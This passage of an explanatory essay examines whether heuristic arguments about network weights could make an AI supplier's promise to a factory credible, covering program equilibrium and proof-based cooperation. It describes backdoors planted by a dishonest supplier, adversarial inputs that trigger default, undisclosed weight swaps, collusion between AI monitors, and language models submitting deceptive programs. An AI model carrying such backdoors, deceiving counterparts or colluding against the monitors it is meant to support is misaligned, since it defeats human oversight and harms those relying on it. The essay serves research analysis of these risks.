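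Many promises are harder to state. For example, the factory might want the agent to act in good faith, but nobody can write a program that checks this. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about specific properties, such as whether a system took an irreversible action without confirmation. For anything else, the commenter argued, people still have to decide what counts as acceptable in each context. A heuristic argument could therefore support a contract's delivery clause much more easily than a clause requiring good faith.

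### What if the supplier is dishonest?

The supplier trains the network and may also provide the explanation π. The estimator does not check π, and a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor that no efficient analysis of the finished weights can detect.

A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues shows how much such a deception could matter. If both players can always replace their program with one that takes a different action but looks the same to the other player, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, in which neither can read the other's program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means both defect. The theorem requires the two programs to look exactly the same, whereas a backdoored network looks the same only to someone with limited computing power. The factory's computing power is also limited, so the practical effect could be similar.

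The factory could ask for access to the training run and build the explanation itself, or ask a neutral party to do so. An honest supplier would have a reason to agree. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) point out that a party that wants trust might make its AI easier to understand or help pay for the analysis, while an adversarial party might obfuscate its AI. A supplier's refusal would therefore be informative. But the factory can't yet treat the lack of a good explanation as a warning sign, because ARC can't fully explain even an honestly trained network with 432 parameters.

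Even a truthful explanation may be incomplete. A proof remains valid, but a new argument could raise a heuristic estimate of the default chance from 3% to 30% after the factory has paid. The factory's decision would still have been reasonable, since it used the best estimate available at the time. More seriously, the supplier knows the network better and may have withheld the damaging argument. The two sides could agree in advance on an estimator, a computing budget and a deadline for arguments. This would settle which number the contract uses, but the number could still be wrong, and there is no generally accepted estimator.

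### Who chooses the situation?

If one in a million inputs in S makes the agent default, the average chance of default is far below the factory's 10% limit. But a rival buyer who finds such an input can send it deliberately, which makes default certain. The supplier could do the same if it regretted the deal.

An average over S is therefore enough only if the inputs come from ordinary business. If they could come from people who would profit from a default, the factory needs a worst-case claim that covers at least every input those people could find. ARC's conjecture about averages would not support such a claim.

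An explanation might still help the factory look for dangerous inputs. Christiano expects ARC's methods to find certain kinds of adversarial example by identifying the assumptions a network's performance depends on and then violating them. The factory could do this before paying and ask the supplier to fix what it finds. Finding nothing would be evidence in the agent's favor, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the search compares with what a rival could do.

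### Will the same network make the decision?

This analysis concerns a particular set of weights, and much of the theory assumes that these are the weights that will run. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that work on program equilibrium assumes complete information about the other agent's code. In Tennenholtz's model, a shared computer runs the players' submitted programs, so nobody can show one program and use another. The factory has no such assurance if the supplier runs the agent on its own machines.

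This uncertainty adds to the estimated default chance. Suppose the estimate for the weights is 3%, and there is a 5% chance that the supplier will run different weights that always default. The total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 7.9%, which is still acceptable. With an 8% chance of different weights, the total is about 10.8%, and the factory should decline. Beyond a certain point, the factory gains more from better evidence about which weights the supplier will run than from a more accurate 3% estimate.

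The supplier could also retrain the agent in good faith. Even a small update might change what it does in S, so the factory would need a new estimate after each update. An agent that keeps learning during use would have no fixed weights to analyze. A reader of Christiano's post asked whether ARC's agenda extends to such systems, but nobody replied in the thread. The agent might also pass the decision to a person or a new AI, and an analysis of the agent's own weights would not cover what they decide.

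One remedy is to freeze a copy of the network and give it sole control over this decision. A third party could hold the copy and run it if the price doubles. The promise would then depend on the frozen copy, so the supplier could keep updating the agent for other purposes.

However, a decision that nobody can change is dangerous if something happens that neither side foresaw. Evidence that makes a promise believable can also make a threat believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that AI commitments could prevent recourse in high-stakes situations and enable extortion and brinkmanship.

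Credible promises between AI systems can also harm other people. Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to model collusion between AI agents that are supposed to monitor one another. In their experiments, programs generally cooperated more when given more information about each other.

### What if each side is estimating the other?

So far only the factory has had to make an estimate. Now suppose that both sides use networks and must act at the same time. The factory's network pays only if it estimates at least a 90% chance that the supplier will deliver, and the supplier's network delivers only if it estimates at least a 90% chance that the factory will pay.

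If both estimates are 100%, both networks act, and if both are 0%, neither does, so the estimates are correct either way. The rules don't determine which happens. Löb's theorem resolves the corresponding question for two DUPOCs in favor of cooperation, but there is no known equivalent for heuristic estimates. Each estimator would have to estimate the output of another estimator that is analyzing it, and ARC has no settled account of how an estimator should reason even about its own output. Direct simulation could go on forever, since each simulated network would start simulating the other.

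The results for proofs suggest that small differences in the decision rule could matter a great deal. Critch and colleagues also study CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems more trusting than DUPOC. The argument is of the same kind as the one showing that two DUPOCs cooperate. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when a DUPOC meets a CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved, for their proof system, that the DUPOC defects and the CUPOD cooperates.

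Some pairings are still unresolved, even for programs a few lines long, when one program's action depends on whether another program's search for a proof fails. Proving that a search failed may take a longer proof than the search allowed, and nobody knows in general how much longer.

### Could the agent write its promise as a program?

The factory may not need to analyze the whole network if the agent can write a short program that makes the decision. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models play games by submitting programs that the other side could read. The models produced cooperative strategies and reached approximate program equilibria, but some strategies were deceptive. The factory would therefore still have to check the code, but it could read a short program or prove what the program does, which it can't do for a large network.

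For the copper contract, the program could be a single rule that releases the shipment at the agreed price if the factory has paid. A third party could run it, and the factory wouldn't need a heuristic argument. This works because the promise is simple. If the contract allowed the supplier to withhold copper in an emergency, someone or something would have to judge what counts as one. If the program left that judgment to the network, the factory would again need to know how the network behaves in situations it can't test.
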